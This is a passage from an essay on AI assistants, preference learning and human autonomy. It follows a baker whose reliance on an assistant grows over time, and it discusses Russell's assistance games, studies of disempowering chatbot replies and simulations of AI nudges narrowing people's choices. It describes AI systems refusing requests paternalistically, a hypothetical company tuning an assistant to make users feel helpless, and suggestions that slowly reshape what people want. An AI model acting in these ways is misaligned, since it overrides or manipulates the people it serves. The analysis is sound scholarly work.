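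There are also far too many histories to rank one by one. If Ruth decides each week for a year whether to delegate her pricing, there are 2⁵² possible years, or about 4.5 quadrillion, even if nothing else in her life varies. A list of the comparisons she has already made would not help her make a new one.

Restricting the function answers much of this objection, because a restricted function can turn out to be wrong. Suppose Ruth's function depends only on how good a message is and, when it goes to someone she loves, on whether she wrote it. Then she should write to her brother herself even if the assistant's draft is slightly better, and should let the assistant answer the flour supplier. If she sends her brother the assistant's draft whenever it is better, the function is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend compact forms that can still describe events over time, such as temporal logic,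 a formal language for conditions like "Ruth writes the text at some point before the funeral".

Restricting what a utility function can include leaves a lot of power with whoever chooses the restrictions. If a designer's function includes the quality of a message and the time saved, but not who wrote it, nothing Ruth does could lead to a version that represents what she cares about. Any version would have to account for her evenings at the desk in some other way, perhaps as a mistake or a taste for slow work.

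### People who would rather not decide

Ruth's cousin Tom is glad to let a machine decide for him, like the "happy slaves" of *When Autonomy Breaks*. His utility function assigns 8 to histories in which the machine decides and 3 to histories in which he decides, and it represents him as accurately as Ruth's represents her. If only his preferences count, he has lost nothing by letting the machine decide.

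People who agree with Nozick that some things matter whether or not a person desires them will see this as a defect. Others think it right to respect what Tom wants. Forcing him to decide for himself would override the one decision he has clearly made. A nun who takes a vow of obedience also gives up many decisions, and few people think anyone should make her take them back.

The comparison with the nun helps only if Tom resembles her. She knew another kind of life and thought hard about leaving it. If Tom did the same, he may have directed his life by his own judgement when he gave up deciding. If he has never decided anything and cannot imagine doing so, it is less clear that the ranking is his own. Yet both versions of Tom could have the same ranking, and therefore the same utility function. Adding his upbringing to the histories he ranks would not distinguish them, because it would only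 show how he feels about his upbringing, not whether that upbringing gives us a reason to discount his feelings.

A philosopher who believes that autonomy is good for Tom regardless of what he prefers can write a different function that assigns 8 to deciding and 3 to not deciding. This function is mathematically valid, but it represents the philosopher's view of a good life instead of Tom's preferences, so a machine that followed it would not be following Russell's first principle.

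### A person's will as one more good to trade

A person who values her autonomy may still object to how a utility function treats it. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) criticises Russell's design on Kantian grounds. Immanuel Kant used "humanity" to mean people's rational capacity to act out of respect for moral law. Kantians hold that this capacity is the basis of people's rights and that nobody may use a person merely as a means.

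In Wright's example, a patient refuses treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be better for her overall. Wright fears that a machine built to satisfy preferences would assume that she "really" wants the treatment, and would force or manipulate her into it. A utility function could assign 10 to treatment she agrees to and 4 to no treatment, and subtract a penalty for overriding her. If the penalty is 7, forced treatment is worth 3 and the machine leaves her alone, but if the penalty is 5, forced treatment is worth 5 and the machine forces her. Even a penalty of 7 would be too small if treatment she agrees to were worth 20. A fixed penalty therefore protects her only if the benefit of overriding her is smaller than the penalty.

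Making the penalty lexical, so that no benefit could outweigh it, would protect her completely but raise all the difficulties about risk. Suppose, though, that the patient strongly prefers not to be manipulated, so the machine only helps her overcome her fear until she agrees. Wright also objects that the machine would still value her choice only as a means to her overall good. A Kantian machine would respect her refusal first and help her with the fear second.

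That seems too strong as a criticism of every utility function. A function of histories can value a choice for its own sake, and the 5-unit difference between Ruth's two eulogies does not represent any further benefit. Wright's description fits a machine whose utility function counts only the patient's health. The point about trading still stands, though. Suppose a machine could stop five patients from being tricked into treatment by tricking a sixth. If each deception lowers utility by 7, tricking the sixth patient prevents a loss of 35 and causes a loss of 7. Someone who thinks the sixth patient has a right not to be tricked does not think this arithmetic settles whether the machine should do it. A function that counts only the machine's own deceptions would rule out tricking the sixth patient. But a Kantian could fairly reply that somebody had to know the answer first and then find numbers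 to match.

Trading one good for another also requires comparing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, an extra £100 a year in the secure country would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this judgement because it gives each option a single number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied, and the smallest improvement to one would break the tie.

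Sen pointed out that people in this position often have to choose anyway, so the option they pick need not be the one they rank higher. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to compare such options can look irrational to a machine, because she may pick one country on Monday and the other on Tuesday. They would let her answer that she cannot compare them, and would represent her with several utility functions at once, say one for security and one for freedom. One life ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every function and better on one. This represents her more accurately, but it often gives no answer, including in the hard cases where autonomy conflicts with comfort.

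### A kind master

A slave with a kind master might do whatever he likes and get what he wants. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that he is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, and he defines freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, a person's freedom depends on who has power over them, whether or not that power is used.

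Another company runs the assistant that Ruth's bakery depends on. In two possible versions of the rest of her life, she and the company do the same things. In one, the company could change her prices or cut her off whenever it liked, but never does. In the other, the law and the software's design prevent it from doing either. If histories include only what people do, a utility function of histories must give both lives the same number, much as a function of end results gave the same number to both eulogies.

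The formal remedy is again to include more in the outcome, this time what other people could have done. This is mathematically possible. Measures of empowerment, which quantify what a person's own actions could bring about, also depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. But every event Ruth wanted has happened in both lives, and she might not even know which one she is living. Preference satisfaction therefore seems an odd description of what she has in the second life and lacks in the first.

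Some philosophers doubt that unused power needs separate treatment. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that what reduces the slave's freedom is the likelihood that his master will stop him from doing one thing or another. Likelihoods are easy to include in an expected utility calculation. If losing the bakery would lower Ruth's utility by 500 units and there is a 2% chance that the company will ruin her, its power lowers her expected utility by 10 units. Pettit replies that even a master who is certain to stay kind leaves the slave dependent on his goodwill. Probabilities are enough unless one accepts Pettit's reply, in which case the outcomes must include the power itself.

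In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit described power as arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. A machine built on Russell's principles, with the sole objective of realising Ruth's preferences, has to track them by design, so by that definition it might not dominate her even if it ran her whole life. In later work Pettit put more weight on whether the person affected controls the power, and the company, not Ruth, controls the design of her assistant. On this view, Ruth would gain a good deal of freedom from being able to run the bakery for a month without the assistant, and little from having a more considerate one.

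### Representing a value and justifying it

Ruth's ranking of the two eulogies also leaves out why she prefers to write her own. She may have promised her father, she may want the words to come from her, or she may think the assistant writes badly. Each reason gives the same ranking of the two histories but leads to different preferences elsewhere. A promise to her father covers only his funeral, while a wish to use her own words also applies to the letter to her brother and perhaps to birthday cards. If she thinks the assistant writes badly, her preference might change after its next update.

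Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one thing is better than another in some respect or overall. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or kindness, then weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides. This model could represent Ruth's reasons as well as her ranking, though someone would still have to find out what those reasons were.

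Reasons matter even more when we ask whether a preference should count. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. Her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Economists and philosophers have proposed corrections, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or asking what a person would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues object that these corrections depend on judgements from outside the preference framework. A person's ranking cannot settle whether a choice she made while exhausted or grieving should count. One could include all the reasons in the descriptions of the outcomes, but Edelman and colleagues think there would then be too many possible outcomes to manage.

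Researchers often leave such judgements unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied on preferences as a stand-in. The review found these papers through citations of four well-known ones closely tied to training models on human preferences, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who would work with preferences anyway.

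Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI assistant to aim for the standards of a good assistant instead of individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, which might require the assistant to ask before drafting a eulogy, or to leave its owner able to manage without it. People would still disagree about what a good assistant does for someone like Tom.

A function's ability to represent a value is no evidence that the value is good. A tyrant could give 8 to histories in which he decides for everybody and 3 to those in which people decide for themselves, and his ranking would meet the same formal conditions as Ruth's. A value is also no less important because representing it takes several numbers or requires outcomes to include powers that nobody used. The mathematics can't be used to justify giving Ruth's part in the eulogy 5 extra units. The justification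 might be an argument like Bradford's about achievement or Kant's about respect, or it might be what Ruth would say about her father.

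## What a machine that learns preferences would do

A utility function can represent Ruth's preference for pricing her own cakes, but nobody gives her assistant that function. The assistant has to infer her preferences from what she does, and on most evenings she asks it for the price, so it may wrongly infer that she would rather not set the price herself.

### The shoelace reply

Russell answered this worry by arguing that people do not want to be enfeebled, so a machine serving their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, like a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. An advantage of this argument is that it needs no special rule about autonomy. But it depends on people having this preference, and on the machine detecting it in behaviour that often suggests the opposite.

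In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, interviewer Robert Wiblin found the comparison of machines to parents patronising. Russell agreed that it was the wrong model, because people are not the machines' children and are supposed to be in charge of them. He knew of no relationship in nature or human society that fit better.

The image also makes refusing look easier than it is. When a four-year-old wants her shoes tied, her parent refuses for the sake of the older child she will become, and doesn't need to believe that she secretly wants a refusal. Russell's machine has to infer something like that about Ruth before it can refuse her, because its only objective is to satisfy her preferences, and if the inference is wrong, the refusal has no other justification.

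### When the machine should stand back

An assistance game makes the reply precise enough to check. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) originally defined it as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without anyone having to program those behaviors.

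Suppose a customer orders a wedding cake from Ruth. The assistant can tell Ruth what to charge or leave her to work it out. It has not learned whether she wants only the right price or wants to do the pricing herself.

| | Assistant gives the price | Ruth works it out |
|---|---|---|
| She wants only the result | 10 | 6 |
| She wants to do it herself | 3 | 9 |

If p is the probability that she wants to do it herself, the average value of each action is:

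Giving the price: 10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p

Standing back: 6(1 − p) + 9p = 6 + 3p

The two are equal when p is 0.4, so the assistant should stand back once that probability is at least 40%.

The assistant needs a starting probability. Russell expects machines to form a general picture of human preferences from sources such as novels, then refine it for each person they deal with. Suppose this gives 30% for Ruth. Giving the price is then worth 7.9 and standing back is worth 6.9, so the assistant gives the price.

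The assistant could do better by asking Ruth. If it knew for certain which kind of person she was, it would get 10 units in 70% of cases and 9 in the other 30%, or 9.7 on average. A reliable answer is worth 1.8 units, so the assistant should ask whenever the interruption would reduce her benefit by less than that. This is the deference Russell wants from a machine that is unsure of its objective. But an answer Ruth gives at nine in the evening may not be reliable.

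### Six requests in ten

Over two weeks Ruth gets ten orders and asks the assistant to price six of them. She prepares her quotes after closing, when she is tired. Suppose tired people who want to do their own pricing still ask for the price 60% of the time, while people who want only the result ask 90% of the time.

Each request then multiplies the odds that she wants to do it herself by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Each order she prices alone multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The odds start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43:

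0.43 × (2/3)⁶ × 4⁴ ≈ 9.6

Odds of 9.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 91%, so the assistant should stand back, even though she asked for help more than half the time.

Suppose a second assistant assumes that people who want to do their own pricing ask for the price only 5% of the time, which might be true of them in the morning. Each request then divides the odds that she wants to do it herself by 18, and each order she prices alone multiplies them by 9.5. After the same fortnight, the assistant's estimate of the probability that she wants to do it herself is about 0.01%, so it gives her the price every time. If she does want to do the work, she gets 3 from each cake instead of 9.

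Watching her for longer makes the error worse. If she keeps asking six times in ten, after twenty orders the second assistant puts the odds at about one in 40 million. The uncertainty that was supposed to restrain the machine disappears because its model of how tired people behave is wrong.

But the assistant's model of her weakness doesn't have to be exact. The table shows what the assistant would conclude from the same six requests under different assumptions.

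| Assumed rate of asking among people who want to do it themselves | Probability that Ruth is one of them | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | Stands back |
| 50% | 89% | Stands back |
| 30% | 59% | Stands back |
| 20% | 17% | Gives the price |
| 5% | 0.01% | Gives the price |

General results also suggest that small errors in a machine's model of a person are tolerable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about human behaviour, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. But large errors matter a lot. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harms inference far more than the irrationality itself does. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see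 a better one further off. A machine that models her as far-sighted but prone to random slips infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one. Ruth's tiredness is similar, because it always pushes her towards asking and so doesn't average out as random slips would.

Ruth could correct the second assistant by pricing the next four orders herself, which would raise its probability to about 45%. But if she gives in 60% of the time, her chance of pricing all four herself is less than 3%.

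An experiment in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how much a person can help a robot by teaching it. Simulated people and robots cooked together, and only the person knew the recipe. When the person chose actions that would show the robot which recipe they wanted, the pairs made the right dish 94% of the time, averaged over four kinds of robot. When the person acted as if cooking alone, with occasional slips, the pairs made the right dish 41% of the time. The person's behaviour made a larger difference than the robot's assumptions about it. But to teach her assistant this way, Ruth would need the self-control she lacks in the evenings.

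### Telling a want from a weakness

The rates of 60% and 90% were invented. A real assistant would have to learn them, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that it cannot learn them from behaviour alone. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her weaknesses. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

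Suppose Ruth prices cakes herself in the mornings and asks for help in the evenings. She may want to do the work herself but be too tired in the evenings. Or she may enjoy pricing in the mornings and want only the answer in the evenings, in which case she has no weakness. Or she may never want to do it, but be too proud to ask for help in the mornings, when her staff are watching. Each explanation fits everything she does, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

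Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help identify what Ruth wants, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that at every moment she wants exactly what she is doing. Even a sensible explanation has an alternative that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it.

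The machine therefore needs normative assumptions, such as that Ruth's rested judgement counts for more than her tired one. People make these assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree, which is presumably how Ruth's friends can tell that she is overdoing it. So the proof doesn't make the task hopeless, but it does mean somebody has to choose the assumptions, and for Ruth's assistant that is probably a developer who has never met her.

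Experiments can reveal some things that observation cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. If the distortion is constant, such a person can behave exactly like an unbiased person in a different environment, and an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess whether the person is biased. Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to expose. The observer makes a person's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, while someone with confirmation bias tends to stay with it. This test does not detect some constant biases.

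Ruth's assistant could also test whether tiredness explains her choices by offering the same help at nine in the morning and nine at night. If she accepted it 90% of the time at both hours, tiredness would be a poor explanation. If she accepted it 5% of the time in the morning and 60% at night, the difference would show that the hour matters, but not which of her answers the assistant should act on.

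### What people ask of Claude, and how they rate it

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often people hand over judgements and decisions that matter to them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale.

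A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for three kinds of harm. In reality distortion, the AI could leave someone with false beliefs, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her. In value judgement distortion, she lets the AI tell her what is right or wrong. In action distortion, it takes over actions or decisions that ought to express her values, such as the wording of a message ending a relationship. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

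| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is severe when someone hands over many decisions in different parts of her life, as Ruth had done by her third year. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. People mostly asked for this help themselves, with questions like "what should I do?", and Claude gave it.

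These rates are probably a poor measure of how common enfeeblement is. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a dependence that built up over three years, and their definition does not count a faded skill as a harm in itself. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found them for action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, including some from people who had sent messages Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". That figure is likely an underestimate, because few people return to a chat to report a regret.

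Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had made a judgement or taken an action that was not true to their values. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

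These ratings matter because developers have used similar feedback to train assistants. They often build a *preference model*, a program that learns from people's judgements of different replies and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the batches grew. It would have risen if the preference model favoured such replies and fallen if it discouraged them. Training on these scores would therefore give people little protection, though it would not push strongly towards disempowerment either.

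In one of the paper's examples, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten, and is too tired to think clearly. The user asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat now, rest for ten minutes, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but ends by asking which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. Sharma and colleagues count the first as disempowering, but it isn't obvious that the preference model was wrong to score it higher. Whether to eat before finishing a report rarely involves a person's deepest values. An equally directive reply would be more worrying if Ruth had asked whether to open a second shop.

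Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People who want only the result would approve of an assistant that decides for them, but so would tired people who are grateful at the time but would rather have decided for themselves. Researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had rested, or some months later, to tell the two groups apart. Like Ruth's second assistant, a system trained only on immediate approval would take what tired people ask for as what they want.

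### Refusing her, and letting her overrule

Suppose Ruth's assistant correctly models her tiredness and refuses to give her the price. Of every 100 people with her record of six requests in ten, about 91 want to do the pricing themselves and gain 6 units each time the assistant refuses. The other nine lose 4 units each time. Refusing is clearly better on average, but the nine can legitimately complain of paternalism. They are adults who asked for a simple service, and a machine refused it for their own good when it was wrong about what they wanted.

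Some of the 91 may object as well, because people can want the final say even over decisions they would rather not have made. If a refusal causes Ruth c units of annoyance or humiliation, the assistant should refuse only when the probability that she wants to do the work herself is at least (4 + c)/10. If c is 2, the threshold rises from 40% to 60%. If c is more than 6, the assistant should never refuse, even when it is certain that she wants to do the work. A preference-based machine can therefore have a reason to avoid paternalism, but how well this protects Ruth depends on the size of c. The fixed penalty for overriding a patient who refuses treatment has the same limit.

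The machine could instead let Ruth overrule its refusals. If she does so every time, the refusals achieve nothing. Assuming she does want to do the pricing, ten orders in which she asks for the price six times are worth 6 × 3 + 4 × 9, or 54, whereas doing all ten herself would be worth 90. But people don't always insist, and if she does the work herself after half of the refusals, the total rises to 72. A small obstacle can therefore recover half of what she was losing, while delaying someone who wants only the price by a few seconds.

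The assistant would also learn from being overruled. Suppose people who want only the price insist 95% of the time when it refuses. If Ruth asks and then insists on three orders in a row, the probability that she wants to do the work herself falls from 91% to 29%, and the assistant stops refusing. The chance of doing this on the next three orders is about 63% for someone who wants only the price and about 3% for someone who wants to do the work. Over a long enough period, even someone who wants to do the work is likely to lapse three times in a row, after which the assistant would stop refusing her too.

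A machine can also be too sure of a wrong guess to be corrected. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. Only the person knows which shape she wants. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only correct move for her shape, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape. A robot that assumes she is simply building will treat a side block as weak evidence for her shape. If it was 30% confident in her shape, the side block raises that to only 46%, so it builds the other one. When its initial confidence is below one-third, no move she makes at that point can change what it builds.

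Their solution is a robot that interprets her moves as signals of which shape she wants. Someone who wanted the other shape could have signaled that with the other move, so the robot now takes a side block as evidence that she wants hers. In the kind of task they study, where each goal can have its own signal, the person can get whichever shape she wants, however wrong the robot was at the start.

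We would want this from a machine that people can correct. But an assistant that took each of Ruth's requests as a deliberate message would also obey her at nine at night. To protect her wish to do the pricing herself, it has to discount some of what she tells it, and the more it discounts, the harder it is for her to correct it when it has misjudged her. This conflict seems unavoidable as long as the assistant has to interpret her requests one at a time.

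### Settling it in advance

One way out is for the assistant to ask Ruth beforehand, perhaps on a Sunday morning, what it should do when she wants a price late at night. If she told it to refuse, a later refusal would be something she had requested. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, and their list of replies that avoid disempowerment includes asking whether someone wants advice or help thinking the problem through.

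But Ruth may not know on Sunday how she will feel on Thursday night, and people can plan too ambitiously when they are rested. The assistant still needs a reason to prefer her Sunday answer when it conflicts with what she wants on Thursday. It also can't ask about everything, since someone who hands over decisions because deciding is tiring won't want to answer a long list of questions about which ones to hand over.

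Ruth could go further and bind herself, for instance by locking the pricing function after six o'clock. Economists have studied such choices in people who give too much weight to the present. Someone who expects to do this may lock up her savings so that she can't spend them later. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that researchers have taken demand for such *commitment devices* as evidence that people expect to change their minds.

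Ruth's willingness to accept a lock would also give the assistant much better evidence of what she wants than any number of late-night requests. The lock raises the value of ten orders from 54 to 90 if she wants to do her own pricing, but lowers it from 96 to 60 if she wants only the result and would have asked for nine prices out of ten.

But locks help only people who foresee their weakness, and Ruth drifted into dependence without noticing. If her father falls ill and she has no time for quotations, she also needs a way to open the lock. If she can open it whenever she likes, the assistant is again refusing to overrule her. If the assistant decides what counts as an emergency, it is judging her excuses, which is the paternalism the lock was meant to avoid. And unless every assistant honours the lock, she can ask a different one.

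A gentler option is to change the assistant's default behavior. Unless told otherwise, it could show Ruth how to start the calculation, check her figures and give the full price only if she asks again. Liu and colleagues compare current AI with a good mentor, who watches how a student is developing and knows when not to help. In the Turkish school, the tutoring version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers, and the results suggest that such a design can avoid harming learning. But those pupils could not switch to the ordinary chat during a session, whereas Ruth could get the full price by asking again.

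Liu and colleagues leave open whether an AI that teaches through questions would preserve people's persistence. They expect such changes to be only "band-aids", because people will still be tempted to hand the work to the AI. A default also has to suit people the developer knows nothing about, and hints would annoy a baker who only wants the price. Nor would hints strengthen Ruth's habit of deciding, since she could become excellent at pricing and still have no opinion about a second shop.

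Both groups of researchers would rather change what developers train assistants to achieve. Liu and colleagues want the goal to include what people can do without AI, and Sharma and colleagues suggest learning from long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. An assistant could ask Ruth in a year whether she was glad of its help. Her answer would be better evidence than a thumbs up given at nine at night, when she was tired and had a quotation to finish, unless the year of help had changed what she wanted.

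## When help changes the preferences it serves

Suppose the assistant does ask Ruth after a year, and she says she is very glad of its help. When the year began, she wanted to price her own cakes and asked for the answer only because she was tired. Now she has come to like being looked after, and she wants the assistant to do it even on a Sunday morning when she has slept well.

An assistant that keeps giving Ruth the price is no longer misreading her. A year ago, it could have found out what she wanted by asking at a better time, but she no longer has that hidden wish. Under Russell's principles, machines should serve the current preferences of living people. He presents this as an advantage, since nobody today would want machines to keep serving the tastes of Romans who enjoyed gladiator fights. By that standard the assistant is doing well, but the Ruth of a year ago would have been sorry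 to see how she turned out.

Russell distinguishes preference *change* from preference *update*, in which a person learns more about what she already preferred, as when someone tries durian for the first time and finds that she likes it. Perhaps Ruth always found pricing dull and noticed only after a year off, or perhaps she used to enjoy it and lost the taste for it along with the skill. She would give the same answer on Sunday either way, and she may not know which is true.

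If her preferences changed, knowing more about her would not tell us whether her earlier or her later preferences should count. Doctors already face this problem. Russell points out that people's preferences about medical treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, so a doctor may have to choose between what a patient used to want and what they want now.

### The fox and the grapes

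An *adaptive preference* is one that has shifted to fit what a person can get or has become used to. The term comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a starving fox cannot reach ripe grapes at the top of a trellis and declares them too green and fit only for louts.

Elster used the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already sure he could not have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

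Ruth could relearn pricing, unlike the fox in the fable, who could not reach the grapes. But she would now take an hour to do badly what the assistant does at once, and people in that position may well decide that the work was always a chore.

Elster accepted some kinds of adjustment to circumstances. A climber whose knees have failed may deliberately take up watercolours and come to love them, which Elster calls character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that Elster had trouble distinguishing this from what the fox does. The difference can't simply be that the climber is conscious of the process, because people form most preferences unconsciously, including ordinary ones such as wanting dinner. Colburn's answer is that adaptation depends on *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the real explanation for her preference.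 The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he says so because he can't reach them.

Somebody could therefore try telling Ruth that she stopped liking the work at about the time she stopped being good at it. If she accepts that explanation and remains content, her contentment does not depend on hiding it from herself.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is less concerned with how a preference formed than with what the person goes without. She has written about women in India who accepted lower wages than men without complaint, and she argues that their acceptance does not make the wages fair. She judges people's situations by a list of capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. One is the ability to form a view of a good life and plan one's own. People need to have these capabilities but don't have to use them, so a person with plenty of food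 may still choose to fast. By this standard, Ruth may leave all her pricing to the assistant, but if she can no longer form an opinion about a second shop, she has lost something important even if she doesn't mind. The approach gives a clear answer because the list does not depend on what Ruth prefers. For the same reason, the approach cannot come from a machine whose only objective is to satisfy preferences.

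Calling someone's preference adaptive can also be disrespectful, because it suggests that they do not know their own mind and that an outsider may discount what they say. A woman who accepts low wages may understand her position and be making the best of it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories on which people can be autonomous only in social conditions that meet a moral standard, which oppressive conditions do not. Because autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism, these theories would leave oppressed people with less protection from interference than everyone else, which Khader considers perverse.

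Nobody oppresses Ruth, but a developer could treat her in much the same way. If an assistant could classify any liking for help as adaptive and ignore it, its users would have no way to ask for help and be believed. The assistant would do better to treat the label as a reason to talk to Ruth about how she came to like being helped.

### What makes a preference her own

Russell does not think contentment is enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin suggested that if machines turned out to be conscious, people could design them to be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell replied that we would not want a human being to live as a servant with no freedom, kept happy with drugs. The drugged servant's current preferences are satisfied, so Russell's objection must rest on something else, such as how the servant came to have those preferences.

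The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as living by motives that she takes as her own and that do not result from manipulative or distorting forces. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions matters more.

Harry Frankfurt emphasised whether a person takes her motives as her own. People have higher-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it, so the craving moves him but he does not endorse it. On accounts that build on Frankfurt's idea, a desire is a person's own when she endorses it through her higher-order desires. Contented Ruth easily meets this condition, because she wants the assistant to set her prices and is glad that she does.

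But the year that changed what Ruth wants may also have changed what she wants to want, in which case her endorsement shows only that the change was thorough. A clearer case is Marilyn Friedman's example, which Colburn discusses, of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. An account based on endorsement gives priority to her wish to obey, although her reluctance may be the more independent part of her. Ruth might be in a milder version of this position. On a slow afternoon, she feels like working out a price herself, then decides that this is silly when the assistant is so good at it.

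The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists adaptive preferences and excessive deference to other people's wishes among the hard cases for any theory of autonomy. The assistant's only task is to serve Ruth's wishes, so she isn't deferring to anyone else's, but she does defer to its judgement.

John Christman proposed looking at a preference's history instead. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed, had she been paying attention. She must also be able to reflect on it reasonably, without deceiving herself or being kept from thinking clearly.

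To apply this test, someone could show Ruth the record of her years with the assistant. She might say that she would have agreed to all of it, as she did agree to each step at the time. Or she might be furious to learn that the company had tuned the assistant to make her feel slightly helpless so that she would keep subscribing. Unlike Frankfurt's test, Christman's can distinguish these two histories even if both leave her equally content and equally pleased to be content.

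The historical test is weak because the history Ruth is judging has also shaped how she judges it. The test also requires her to be able to reflect, and someone who has left her decisions to a machine for years may be out of practice. If she can't reflect well enough, the test implies that her preference for the help is not her own. The people who depend most on their assistants would then have the least say over them, which is the result Khader warns against.

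Christman's test still seems better for this problem, because dependence is about how someone's wants developed. It would work best if the assistant asked Ruth early, before she stopped making decisions, how she would feel about gradually losing interest in the work.

### Small nudges that all push the same way

A machine can change what people want without aiming to. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this makes it unsafe to build machines that simply do what people intend, because a machine's suggestions influence what a person wants next, and those wants then guide its later suggestions. If people judge a system by whether they approve of its proposals, its task is also easier when their goals are few and predictable. Mitelut and colleagues therefore expect such systems to narrow people's options over time, even if the systems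 are truthful and do not seek power.

Small computer simulations have tested parts of this argument. In the simplest, a simulated person chooses at random among four options. One always pays 1, and the others pay 4, 10 or 100, with chances of 25%, 10% and 1%, so every option is worth 1 on average. A learning program watches 10,000 choices and keeps updating its estimate of each option's value. Luck keeps shifting these estimates, so the program always has a favourite. Over ten runs, it preferred the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. The program does not influence the person in this simulation, so the result shows only that a well-informed adviser can have favourites among equally good options.

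In the next simulation, the value the person places on each of the four options drifts at random, to represent the ordinary influences of life. After 10,000 steps, the person still uses all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that suggests the option it rates most valuable, and each suggestion slightly raises the value the person places on that option. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing one option almost all the time.

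Random pushes go both ways and mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push. If 10,000 nudges, each 1/200 the size of a push, all favour the same option, they add up to 50 times the size of a push, about half the typical total of the random pushes. The nudges also tend to favour whichever option is already ahead, which widens a lead that began by chance.

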